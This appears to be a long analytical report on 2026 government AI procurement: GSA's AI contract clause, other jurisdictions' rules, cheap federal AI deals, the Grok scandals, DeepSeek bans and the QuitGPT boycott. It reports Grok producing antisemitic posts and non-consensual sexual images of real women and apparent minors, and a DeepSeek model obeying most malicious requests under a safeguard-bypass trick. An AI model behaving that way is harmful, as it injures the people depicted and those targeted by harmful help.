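The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. In 2026 it wrote a single clause for AI contracts and revised it twice after complaints from industry.

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The vendor would not have had to retrain the model, so a lab could presumably have complied by lifting its usage policy and filters while keeping any refusals the model had learned in training. The draft would also have banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities.

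GSA published this draft on 6 March (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). That was eight weeks after Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts and one day after the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products. The timing suggests a common policy but doesn't prove one.

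The June draft pulled back from the "any lawful" licence and required GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". BSA, a software trade group, warned that the draft would "limit federal access to cutting-edge AI products and services".

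GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Most of the duties concern that data. Contractors must keep it separate from other customers' data, must not train on it without authorisation and must delete it when the contract ends. They must also report security incidents within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. When a system works through several steps, it must give the government a summary of the steps it records, but it does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

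The final rule cut back the political terms of the June draft, which had required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" free of "ideological dogmas". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). M-26-04 still requires agencies to write both of its principles into their contracts, so some may add their own neutrality term.

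Three of the terms bear on general model safety. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, listed them:

- The contractor must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less truthful.
- The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors".
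- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

The notice is useful because customers rarely learn that a lab has loosened a model's limits. But the government may hear about a change only after it happens, and the contractor will usually be the first to judge whether it was material. Contractors who build on another company's model also depend on that company for this information, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warned.

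Government testing could partly solve the free-riding problem, since one large buyer would pay to check models that everyone uses. Other buyers would benefit only if they could see the results. Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and test data and had no duty to disclose its methods. A hospital choosing the same model would have seen the results only if an agency decided to publish them.

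The final clause also overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It would therefore override a lab's usage policy where the two conflict. Conflicts should be rarer than under the March draft, because GSA retreated from the "any lawful" licence in June.

The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations that the agency can adopt before formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies use to buy everyday products. Formal rulemaking remained a separate process as of 17 November, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

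### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's approach is closer to asking for a safety assurance. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's purchasing and technology departments to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Companies would attest to their safeguards against harmful bias, civil rights violations and illegal content such as child sexual abuse images, and explain how those safeguards work. Plainly responding to the Anthropic dispute, Newsom also told the state's information security chief to review federal supply chain risk designations, so that California could keep buying from a company if the state found its designation unjustified.

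An attestation is weaker than a test because the company vouches for itself. But it puts a statement on record, and the state could treat a false one as a breach. The order cannot bind any vendor until the certifications appear in contracts.

The European Union offers public buyers model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems. The high-risk version requires the supplier to run a risk management process, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It also lets the buyer audit the supplier.

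The EU clauses are voluntary. The main contract covers payment and liability, so the penalty for a breach varies between purchases. The clauses also suit a system built for a stated purpose better than a subscription to a general chatbot, whose risks depend on what each user asks it to do.

UK guidance is even less demanding. The government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advised departments to assess their data and the likely effects of a system before inviting bids. Procurement Policy Note 017 (2025) gives buyers optional questions about whether a supplier used AI to write its bid or will use it to deliver the service. Neither document requires labs to test their models for dangerous abilities. Under the Procurement Act 2023, ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list for serious misconduct, but this power applies to suppliers of all goods and services.

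| Rule | Status | What the vendor supplies | Who checks | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US) | Issued April 2025 | Information for the agency's own assessment | The agency using the AI | Buyer's own uses |
| M-25-22 (US) | Issued April 2025 | Commitments on data and switching | The buying agency | Buyer's data, dependence on one vendor |
| M-26-04 (US) | Expires December 2027 | Usage policy, model card, guides, feedback channel | The buying agency | Accuracy and political content |
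| GSA clause (US) | In effect since October 2026, formal rulemaking to follow | Data controls, incident reports, notice of weaker guardrails | Contracting officers, with automated tests | Buyer's data, with some model safety |
| California order | Signed March 2026 | Attestations about safeguards | State purchasing and technology departments | Illegal content, bias, civil rights |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary, updated March 2025 | Risk management, documentation, logs | The public buyer, who may audit | Safety of a particular system |
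| UK guidance | Advisory | Answers to the buyer's questions | The buying department | Buyer's own uses |

None of these rules requires outside testing of whether a general model can help with weapons or break into computers. GSA's testing right comes closest, but agencies do not have to use it.

### AI for a dollar

Governments have also bought AI at prices so low that they had little money to withhold from the seller. OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating on behalf of the whole government. Under it, Anthropic gave all three branches access to Claude for $1 from August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026), though the news site Nextgov described the price as $1 per user. Google was charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini under a deal due to expire on 15 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount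 under OneGov* (2026).

Even if Nextgov is right and all of the roughly two million federal civilian employees had accounts, Anthropic would have received about $2 million. At its October run rate, it brings in that much in around 15 minutes. A lower price also means smaller remedies. The final GSA clause caps what a contractor owes for removing its system after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order.

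In October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI moved to charging the government by usage. Anthropic offered 40% off with no minimum purchase, and OpenAI offered 50% off for 27 months. Paying by usage lets the government withhold money by using a company's models less, and because Anthropic set no minimum, the government can cut its use of Claude whenever it likes.

The sums are still small compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic estimated that its discounts would save the government $1 billion, over a period it did not state. If those savings come from the 40% discount on list prices, the government would pay about $1.5 billion. Spread over two years, the annual payments would be just under 1% of Anthropic's October run rate. OpenAI, Google and xAI also signed Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. If all four agreements ran for two years and the Pentagon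 spent the full amount, they would bring in $400 million a year, or about 0.3% of the combined run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

A lab that gives its product away presumably wants something other than that year's revenue, perhaps a reputation as a supplier the government trusts, which could help it sell to banks and hospitals. The change to paid usage also fits the simpler explanation that the dollar deals were an introductory offer. Anthropic reported that Claude for Government had about eight times as many weekly users in October as in February, and that about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude. Outsiders have not checked either figure.

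The Department of Health and Human Services shows how quickly a buyer can come to depend on a supplier. In March it began shutting off Claude after Trump's order. In October it announced that it intended to buy Claude models through a sole-source contract, without competing bids. A department that sees no substitute can't convincingly threaten to leave. GSA's clause, by contrast, should make switching easier because it covers exit planning and the transfer of data to another system.

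### Whether public terms reach private buyers

If government revenue is this small, purchasing rules can have a large effect only if their terms spread to private contracts. The usual argument is that vendors prefer to build one product, so they meet the government's standard for every customer, and private buyers then learn to ask for it.

The best evidence that government purchasing rules can spread a standard to private buyers comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), by Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel, compares California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard, with similar cities that had no such rule. Private developers in the cities with a rule later adopted LEED more often, although the rule did not apply to them. More local professionals also gained LEED accreditation, which suggests that public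 projects gave architects and builders a reason to learn the standard, and private clients could then hire them. Cities that chose such a rule might have had greener private buildings anyway. The paper uses matched cities and statistical methods designed to separate this possibility from the effect of the rule, so its result is reasonably persuasive.

A closer precedent, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), is less encouraging. Since 2011 it has reviewed the security of cloud services so that one agency can reuse another's approval. It has influenced other governments. Texas set up a similar programme that accepts FedRAMP approvals, and a non-profit body built a version for states. Private companies, however, more often ask a cloud supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, both of which came from outside government. Even federal agencies were slow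 to adopt FedRAMP, and the Government Accountability Office found in *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP when approving cloud services.

One reason may be that cloud companies can confine the extra controls to a separate government version, as AI labs can. Claude for Government, which became generally available on 30 September, has FedRAMP High authorisation, but that does not change how Anthropic handles an ordinary subscriber's data. Labs will probably apply GSA's rules on storing and deleting data only to their government versions too.

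Government contract terms about training could affect other customers even if no other buyer adopts them. Training a separate model for the government costs far more than hosting a separate copy, so agencies and private customers often use the same underlying model. If a lab adjusted its training to satisfy GSA's "reasonable efforts" duty on accuracy and objectivity, the change would reach everyone who used that model, including people abroad. The same would be true of limits on dangerous abilities if a government asked for them.

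A government demand to loosen a model's safeguards could also affect the lab's other customers. GSA's March draft avoided this by not requiring vendors to retrain their models, so a lab could have removed safeguards for agencies and kept them for everyone else. Labs can also train separate versions for important customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for the defence and intelligence agencies.

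## Government buyers and the Grok scandals

While the US government was writing its AI purchasing rules, xAI's chatbot Grok caused two international scandals. Grok answers users in public on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns along with xAI. Both scandals mainly harmed people who had bought nothing from xAI, so they are a fair test of whether a public buyer will drop a supplier over harm to others. Several governments blocked Grok or opened investigations. US agencies hesitated over one contract for a few weeks and then bought more from xAI.

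### The posts of July 2025 and the contracts that followed

In early July 2025 xAI updated Grok to make it less "woke" than its rivals. Its system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation, now included an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. The Independent reported that on 8 July Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain, and claimed that Jews run Hollywood. xAI deleted some of the posts, issued a statement and removed the instruction.

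On 14 July xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*) and a place on GSA's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts. Negotiations must have begun well before Grok's posts, so the timing doesn't prove that officials considered the posts and judged them unimportant.

GSA had been preparing a bigger, government-wide deal with xAI, but shortly before the announcement its leaders told staff to take Grok out of the offering. The official reason is unclear, though two employees blamed the antisemitic posts, according to Wired's reporting as relayed by Futurism. In August GSA announced deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not xAI. Then Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, emailed staff that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House), according to Engadget's *The White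 House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*.

On 25 September GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents per agency until March 2027. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, a GSA official said its safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems and looked for their cause. The official said the agency's data office then cleared Grok 4. This is more checking than most customers do, but GSA did not publish the results, and it is not clear whether the testers reached their verdict before or after the White House stepped in.

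The government had almost no money to withhold from xAI, as with GSA's other near-free deals. If 400 agencies had signed up, xAI would have collected $168, so a refusal to buy could have hurt little besides the company's reputation.

### The images of January 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexualised images of real women and apparent minors. On 28 December it reportedly made about one non-consensual sexual image a minute, according to Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*, and the rate had not yet peaked.

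xAI responded in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying customers, which left the abuse available to anyone who subscribed. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block such images in countries where they are illegal.

Most of the pressure between those dates came from regulators. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed within a day, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international affairs in Singapore. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. The same day, Hegseth announced at Musk's rocket company SpaceX that Grok would join the Pentagon's network (Toropin and Klepper, 2026, *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*).

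| Government body | Acted as | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Regulator | Blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, restored it about three weeks later |
| Malaysia | Regulator | Blocked it on 11 January, restored it in under two weeks |
| Philippines | Regulator | Blocked it on 16 January, restored it after five days |
| UK (Ofcom) | Regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January |
| European Commission | Regulator | Opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January |
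| California, Arizona | Law enforcement | Opened investigations; California also sent a cease-and-desist demand |
| US General Services Administration | Buyer | Dropped Grok in summer 2025, signed a deal in September, kept it in 2026 |
| US Department of Defense | Buyer | Signed in July 2025, widened access during 2026 |
| US Department of Veterans Affairs | Buyer | Turned down a bid for a Grok-based product in April 2026 |

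People could get around the blocks by changing their network settings or using a VPN, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026). Even so, the blocks seem to have won some concessions. Malaysia's regulator met representatives of X on 21 January and restored access after the company confirmed extra safety measures, according to ContentAsia. The regulator did not specify the measures, according to The Jakarta Post (2026), so outsiders can't judge how much X conceded. The worldwide change of 14 January came too soon after the first blocks and investigations to credit any particular one. It is hard to credit customers at all, since the largest one was expanding its use of Grok that week.

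The European Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking European law, but that fine was over its verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to its data, not Grok.

### Warnings from inside the agencies

Some officials objected to Grok on safety grounds, and their superiors went ahead anyway. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes objections in several places, relying largely on unnamed people. A GSA team studying AI sent top officials a report that found Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Grok also stayed off USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns, but staff were still told to put xAI's logo on the site.

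The Pentagon's AI ethics team circulated memos questioning Grok's safety. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought governance had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. Under President Biden, the department's AI office had declined to use Grok for reasons that included weak guardrails and too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws). The National Security Agency also found, in a classified review in November 2024, that Grok raised security concerns that Claude and other models did not.

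GSA's report does not necessarily contradict the test that cleared Grok 4 the previous autumn. A model that obeys harmful requests when unfiltered can be acceptable behind filters, and an agency can add its own. The July 2025 posts also came from a public account with its own instructions, which a government version would not have. This is probably the best defence of the purchase. But safeguards on the government version do not protect people harmed by the public one, and an agency that accepts this defence has stopped using its purchasing power to protect them.

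The Journal reported that by February xAI had also accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused. This adds to the evidence that competition gave the Pentagon its leverage. Officials also saw some value in Grok's lack of restraint, because it made Grok good at playing an enemy in war games.

### The letters to the budget office

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, led the campaign against federal use of Grok. On 28 August 2025 more than 30 groups asked OMB to block it. Most of them opposed much of President Trump's programme, but they used his order against "woke AI" to make their case, as Axios (2025) noted. They argued that a model which had called itself MechaHitler was neither neutral nor truthful, and that nobody had published the evaluation OMB's rules called for. They wrote again on 29 October, after the 42-cent deal.

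The third letter, from early February 2026, had 30 signatories and broader demands than the first two. The signatories called on OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how agencies came to approve it, and require xAI to disclose "all safety testing, red-teaming results, and risk assessments" before any further federal use. They were demanding a full safety assurance, which the government could have made a condition of sale.

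Public Citizen told Decrypt that OMB did not reply to the first two letters. Gruenbaum came closest to answering when he told the Wall Street Journal that GSA had followed its procedures and was determined to keep Grok "on schedule". In July, Public Citizen filed a freedom of information request for OMB's reviews of Grok. As far as the group knew, OMB had released none of them, according to its *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use* (2026).

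Senators had little more success. In a February letter, Jon Ossoff asked Hegseth, among other questions, whether the department had examined Grok's earlier incidents before adopting it (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In March, Elizabeth Warren asked for the xAI agreement and an account of its safeguards by the end of the month (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In July she complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" on its AI deals. Both are Democrats in a Senate that Republicans control, so they could not compel an answer.

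The coalition's legal case was weaker than its moral case. OMB's rules on risk cover how an agency uses AI, so an agency that drafts documents with Grok can reply that nobody is using its copy to make fake nude images of people. OMB also issued its memorandum on neutral models in December 2025, after GSA had signed with xAI. The bigger problem was that none of the groups was buying Grok, so they had no purchase to cancel and had to persuade a customer that had shown it wanted the product.

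### Grok's standing by autumn 2026

On paper, xAI's position with the US government kept improving. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. DW listed seven companies, and Warren's office listed those seven plus Oracle. Both lists include SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, and neither includes Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT both went live on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform on 31 August.

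The department had planned to add Grok in early 2026, according to The Western Journal's *Elon Musk's AI Company Confirms Deal With War Department*, so it arrived about half a year late. ChatGPT was also waiting to be added, despite having no comparable scandal, so the scandal may not explain Grok's delay. More than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by then, according to Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. That figure covers the whole platform and doesn't show how many chose Grok.

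Outside the Pentagon, few federal agencies seem to have wanted Grok. Agencies' 2025 inventories name a vendor for more than 400 uses of AI, and Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* found Grok in three. OpenAI's models, including those inside Microsoft Copilot, were used in 234, Google's in 33 and Anthropic's in 26. The three Grok entries were limited trials at a national laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. The Department of Agriculture sponsored Grok for a higher security approval, but three of its IT staff told Reuters they knew of nobody using it.

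Part of this gap comes from timing. GSA's deal dates from late September 2025, so the inventories cover only Grok's first few months, and they leave out the Pentagon. Price can't be the reason, because rivals charged about the same. The people Reuters interviewed mostly talked about quality. A Pentagon source said Grok was "just not the best model out there", and Veterans Affairs rejected it for failing to meet unpublished requirements. Companies rarely used Grok either. Some officials may have avoided it because of the scandals, but low usage doesn't show whether people found it offensive or just worse than its rivals.

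### Why governments acted faster against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a powerful and very cheap model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Within weeks, several governments barred it from official devices. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and Taiwan told its public agencies to avoid it at about the same time. Australia ordered it off federal government systems on 4 February. Several South Korean ministries, including defence, blocked it that week, and New York and Virginia followed.

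These device bans were decisions by users about their own equipment, and regulators acted separately. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on 30 January, and South Korea's suspended new downloads from mid-February until late April, when DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. In South Korea, as with Grok in Malaysia, the company made a change in response to a regulator that could restore access. The device bans were meant to protect the government's information and set no conditions for DeepSeek to meet. They cost the company little because officials had mostly been using a free app.

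The stated reasons were about data. DeepSeek stored what users typed on servers in China, where the law can require companies to assist state intelligence. On 29 January researchers at the security firm Wiz reported that they had found a DeepSeek database, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. Stronger evidence that the model could help people do harm came later, so the first bans can't have rested on it. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

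This fits the idea that buyers protect themselves first. An official who types a secret into DeepSeek endangers the ministry, while Grok's images harmed people outside the agencies that bought it. The approvals that Grok did need also dealt with the buyer's own risks. Its Pentagon accreditation, Impact Level 5, covers whether a system can safely hold sensitive unclassified data, not what the model will produce for someone on X.

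But Grok raised concerns about data too. The NSA's review deterred parts of the Pentagon, according to the Journal, but the department as a whole still went ahead. Foreign ownership may have mattered more than security, because an American company can fix a flaw under an American contract, whereas no contract can release DeepSeek from Chinese law. Or the NSA's concerns may have been modest, or xAI may have dealt with them by 2026. The review is classified, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

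Ownership isn't the whole explanation either. Grok is also foreign to Australia and Taiwan, but it comes from an ally, so the worry was probably about China in particular. Being American did not protect Anthropic in Washington. Musk had the White House's backing when GSA wavered, while Anthropic was in a public fight with the administration, so political favour could explain much of the difference in how the two companies were treated.

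There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. DeepSeek was Chinese, had no political allies in Washington, put users' own data at risk and cost nothing to drop. Grok was American and well connected, and most of the harm fell on people other than its users. A better test would be a government that barred its officials from using a friendly country's chatbot because it had harmed other people. GSA's withdrawal of Grok in summer 2025 may have been such a case, if the two employees were right about the reason, but the White House reversed it within weeks.

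## The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT

US agencies kept buying from xAI after Grok had harmed people outside government, but ordinary users were quicker to punish OpenAI. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged them to cancel ChatGPT, first over a political donation and then over a Pentagon contract that OpenAI had signed hours after the government cut off Anthropic. Within days OpenAI announced changes to the contract. The boycotters claim some of the credit, but employees, lawyers and journalists were also objecting at the time.

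### A protest about a donation

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The donations became public in January 2026, and within weeks a loose group of activists was asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. One organiser said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower charity Psst.org, that friends who heard about the donations told them they would switch. The group's first Instagram post drew 20 million views.

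In mid-February, QuitGPT called OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors" on its website. The Brockmans were the largest donors in the fund's latest filing, but QuitGPT conceded that Crypto.com had given more over the whole of 2025. QuitGPT also said that the US immigration agency, ICE, screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI was paying for a political fund that attacks supporters of AI regulation. It accused ChatGPT of feeding delusions and emotional dependence, and objected to advertising, data centres and OpenAI's move away from its non-profit mission.

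The condition for ending the boycott was much narrower. OpenAI's executives had to commit to stopping all donations to Trump, Republicans and "their Big Tech SuperPAC". OpenAI replied that its employees are free to take part in politics as individuals, and Brockman said he and his wife were supporting policies that advance American innovation, according to Everything-PR.

TechRadar reported that more than 17,000 people had pledged on the site to cancel, or said they already had. The campaign soon claimed 700,000 participants, but that total included anyone who had shared the campaign on social media.

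### The weekend of the Pentagon deal

OpenAI announced its agreement to run models on the Pentagon's classified network on Friday 27 February. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% the next day, and this figure came to represent the reaction. TechCrunch published the estimate first, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Sensor Tower's own analysis, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), gives more detail.

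A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. Lee gave percentages but no counts, so outsiders can't tell how many people deleted the app. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who delete it can still use the website.

US downloads of ChatGPT rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, leaving them about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily US users dropped by 13% on Saturday but were only 2% lower than a week earlier, which suggests that most of the drop was the usual weekend dip. Lee also reported that US visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday were 17% lower than a week earlier, but the earlier date was a Monday, so part of that fall is probably a weekend effect too.

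The effect on Claude was much larger. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the US on Saturday, with ChatGPT still second. On 2 March Claude's US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, so some of the new users were paying.

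Some of this was a buycott, with people choosing Claude to support Anthropic rather than to punish OpenAI. Claude's US downloads jumped by 37% on Friday, as people learned that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, while ChatGPT's downloads were still rising. Claude had also been climbing before the dispute came to a head, from 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February. The last twenty places are much harder to climb than the first hundred, so the dispute probably did turn a popular app into the top one.

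Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Claude's free users had increased by 60% since January, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026). At Lee's ratio, even if all of those new users had left ChatGPT, it would have lost only about 1% of its users.

### What the 2.5 million counts

QuitGPT's own total rose from 1.5 million just after the deal to 2.5 million a few days later. On its site, as quoted by Techrounder, QuitGPT described the 2.5 million as an estimate from "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data". The total therefore included people who had cancelled, promised to cancel or only shared a post, and some may have been counted more than once.

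Some news reports explained that the boycott figures included pledges and shared posts as well as cancellations. Fox 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) did so, as did Farrant's *Cancel ChatGPT* for the figure of 1.5 million. But The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported that 2.5 million users had "already left", and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the 1.5 million as people who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT.

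Even if all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or $600 million a year, which is 3% of its $20 billion annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the total includes people who paid nothing or never left, and the few subscribers who pay $200 a month could hardly make up for them.

| Assumption | Paying subscribers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $20 billion |
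|---|---|---|---|
| All 2.5 million cancelled a paid plan | 2,500,000 | $600 million | 3% |
| Alberto's scenario, in which 10 million leave and 5% of them were paying | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.6% |
| The organisers' own estimate of cancellations | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.24% |
| 2.5 million leave, and as many of them paid as among all users (about 1 in 18) | 140,000 | $33 million | 0.17% |

The table assumes that every boycotter stays away for a year and that OpenAI replaces none of them. Boycotters may be keener users than average, so the last row could be too low.

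In the Psst.org interview, the organisers estimated that there had been 200,000 cancellations and said these had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org noted that it had not checked either number. OpenAI is private and has no daily share price, so the $1.5 billion must be a calculation rather than an observed fall. It works out at about $31 of value for each dollar of lost yearly revenue, which is a plausible multiple for an AI company. The organisers also said that uninstalls had risen by almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for the worst day.

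### From spring to autumn

The campaign continued after news coverage declined. By May the organisers counted 4.5 million supporters, and groups had formed at Harvard, Stanford and other universities. At the University of Edinburgh, one person had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. The organisers did not claim that the university had agreed. The contract brings in about as much as 4,200 subscribers on the $20-a-month plan, so petitioning one purchasing office may be a better use of a campaigner's time than persuading individuals.

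QuitGPT was back in the news in June, this time as a youth movement. In *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, Caswell (2026) linked the renewed attention to OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market. The run-up to a listing is a sensible time to press a company, because investors look closely at subscriber growth before they buy. ChatGPT still remained very popular.

In early March, ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, by Alberto's count. By autumn, weekly users had passed a billion, paying customers had doubled to about 100 million, and OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from just over $20 billion to about $50 billion. The two subscriber counts may use different definitions, but no plausible difference would hide a decline.

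OpenAI might still have grown faster without the boycott. But even the largest loss in the table, 2.5 million subscribers, would be only a twentieth of the number OpenAI added. Revenue stopped growing in October and November, but that was more than seven months after the surge in uninstalls, and OpenAI had other problems by then.

ChatGPT's falling market share isn't evidence that the boycott had an effect either, although the campaign often cited it. ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot app market dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before any organised boycott. People were already trying Gemini, Grok and Claude.

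### Why OpenAI changed the contract

OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic rejected, but its contract also cited existing laws and department policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department agreed that OpenAI could build in technical limits. Answering questions on X on Saturday night, Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Soon afterwards he wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and announced that it would amend the contract so that its systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens, eWeek reported.

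Customers were leaving on those same days, and OpenAI could see its own cancellations long before Sensor Tower published anything. The organisers claim partial credit for the amendment. But a company cannot learn from a cancelled subscription which clause to rewrite. The amendment dealt with a specific legal complaint about surveillance, while QuitGPT's original demand, an end to the donations, was still unmet in May.

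Employees had more direct influence. Many had signed an open letter the week before in support of Anthropic's refusal. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on aligning powerful models with human intentions, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing". Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were meant to calm their own staff. The organisers also cite Altman's admission that he had handled the deal badly, but he made it to employees at an all-hands meeting. AI researchers are much harder to replace than subscribers, and Anthropic was an obvious place for them to go.

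Outside critics probably shaped what the amendment covered. Lawyers and journalists spent the weekend asking whether intelligence agencies could use OpenAI's models to analyse location data bought from commercial brokers. Lawmakers had the least time to act, since the announcement came only days after the deal, though OpenAI may have been anticipating their questions.

The Pentagon also had to agree to any change. It had just lost Anthropic as a supplier and needed a replacement, so OpenAI was in a good position to ask for one. OpenAI also gave up little, since Altman maintained that the company had never intended to allow mass surveillance. Staff and outside critics most likely determined what the amendment said, while the loss of customers added to the urgency. Without OpenAI's internal messages, this is uncertain, and customers could have had more or less influence.

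### How far the terms bind

The contract seems to restrict surveillance more firmly than weapons. Charles Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the part that OpenAI published before the amendment seemed to hold the department to existing interpretations of the laws on mass surveillance. But the published wording did not freeze the department's current policy on autonomous weapons, and the department can change its own policies "whenever it wants". The amendment that eWeek described further strengthened the surveillance terms.

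Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that writing the laws into the contract protects against later changes to them. She also conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Amodei had raised the same problem with the Pentagon. A ban on domestic surveillance is much stronger if it also covers the analysis of data an agency has lawfully bought.

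OpenAI's technical limits could be more useful than the wording of its deal. It planned to run classifiers, which are programs that screen each request and refuse any that appear to cross its red lines. It might also train its models to resist such requests. Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its limits, because its models for the military had some safeguards removed. Mulligan used this to argue that OpenAI's deal was safer.

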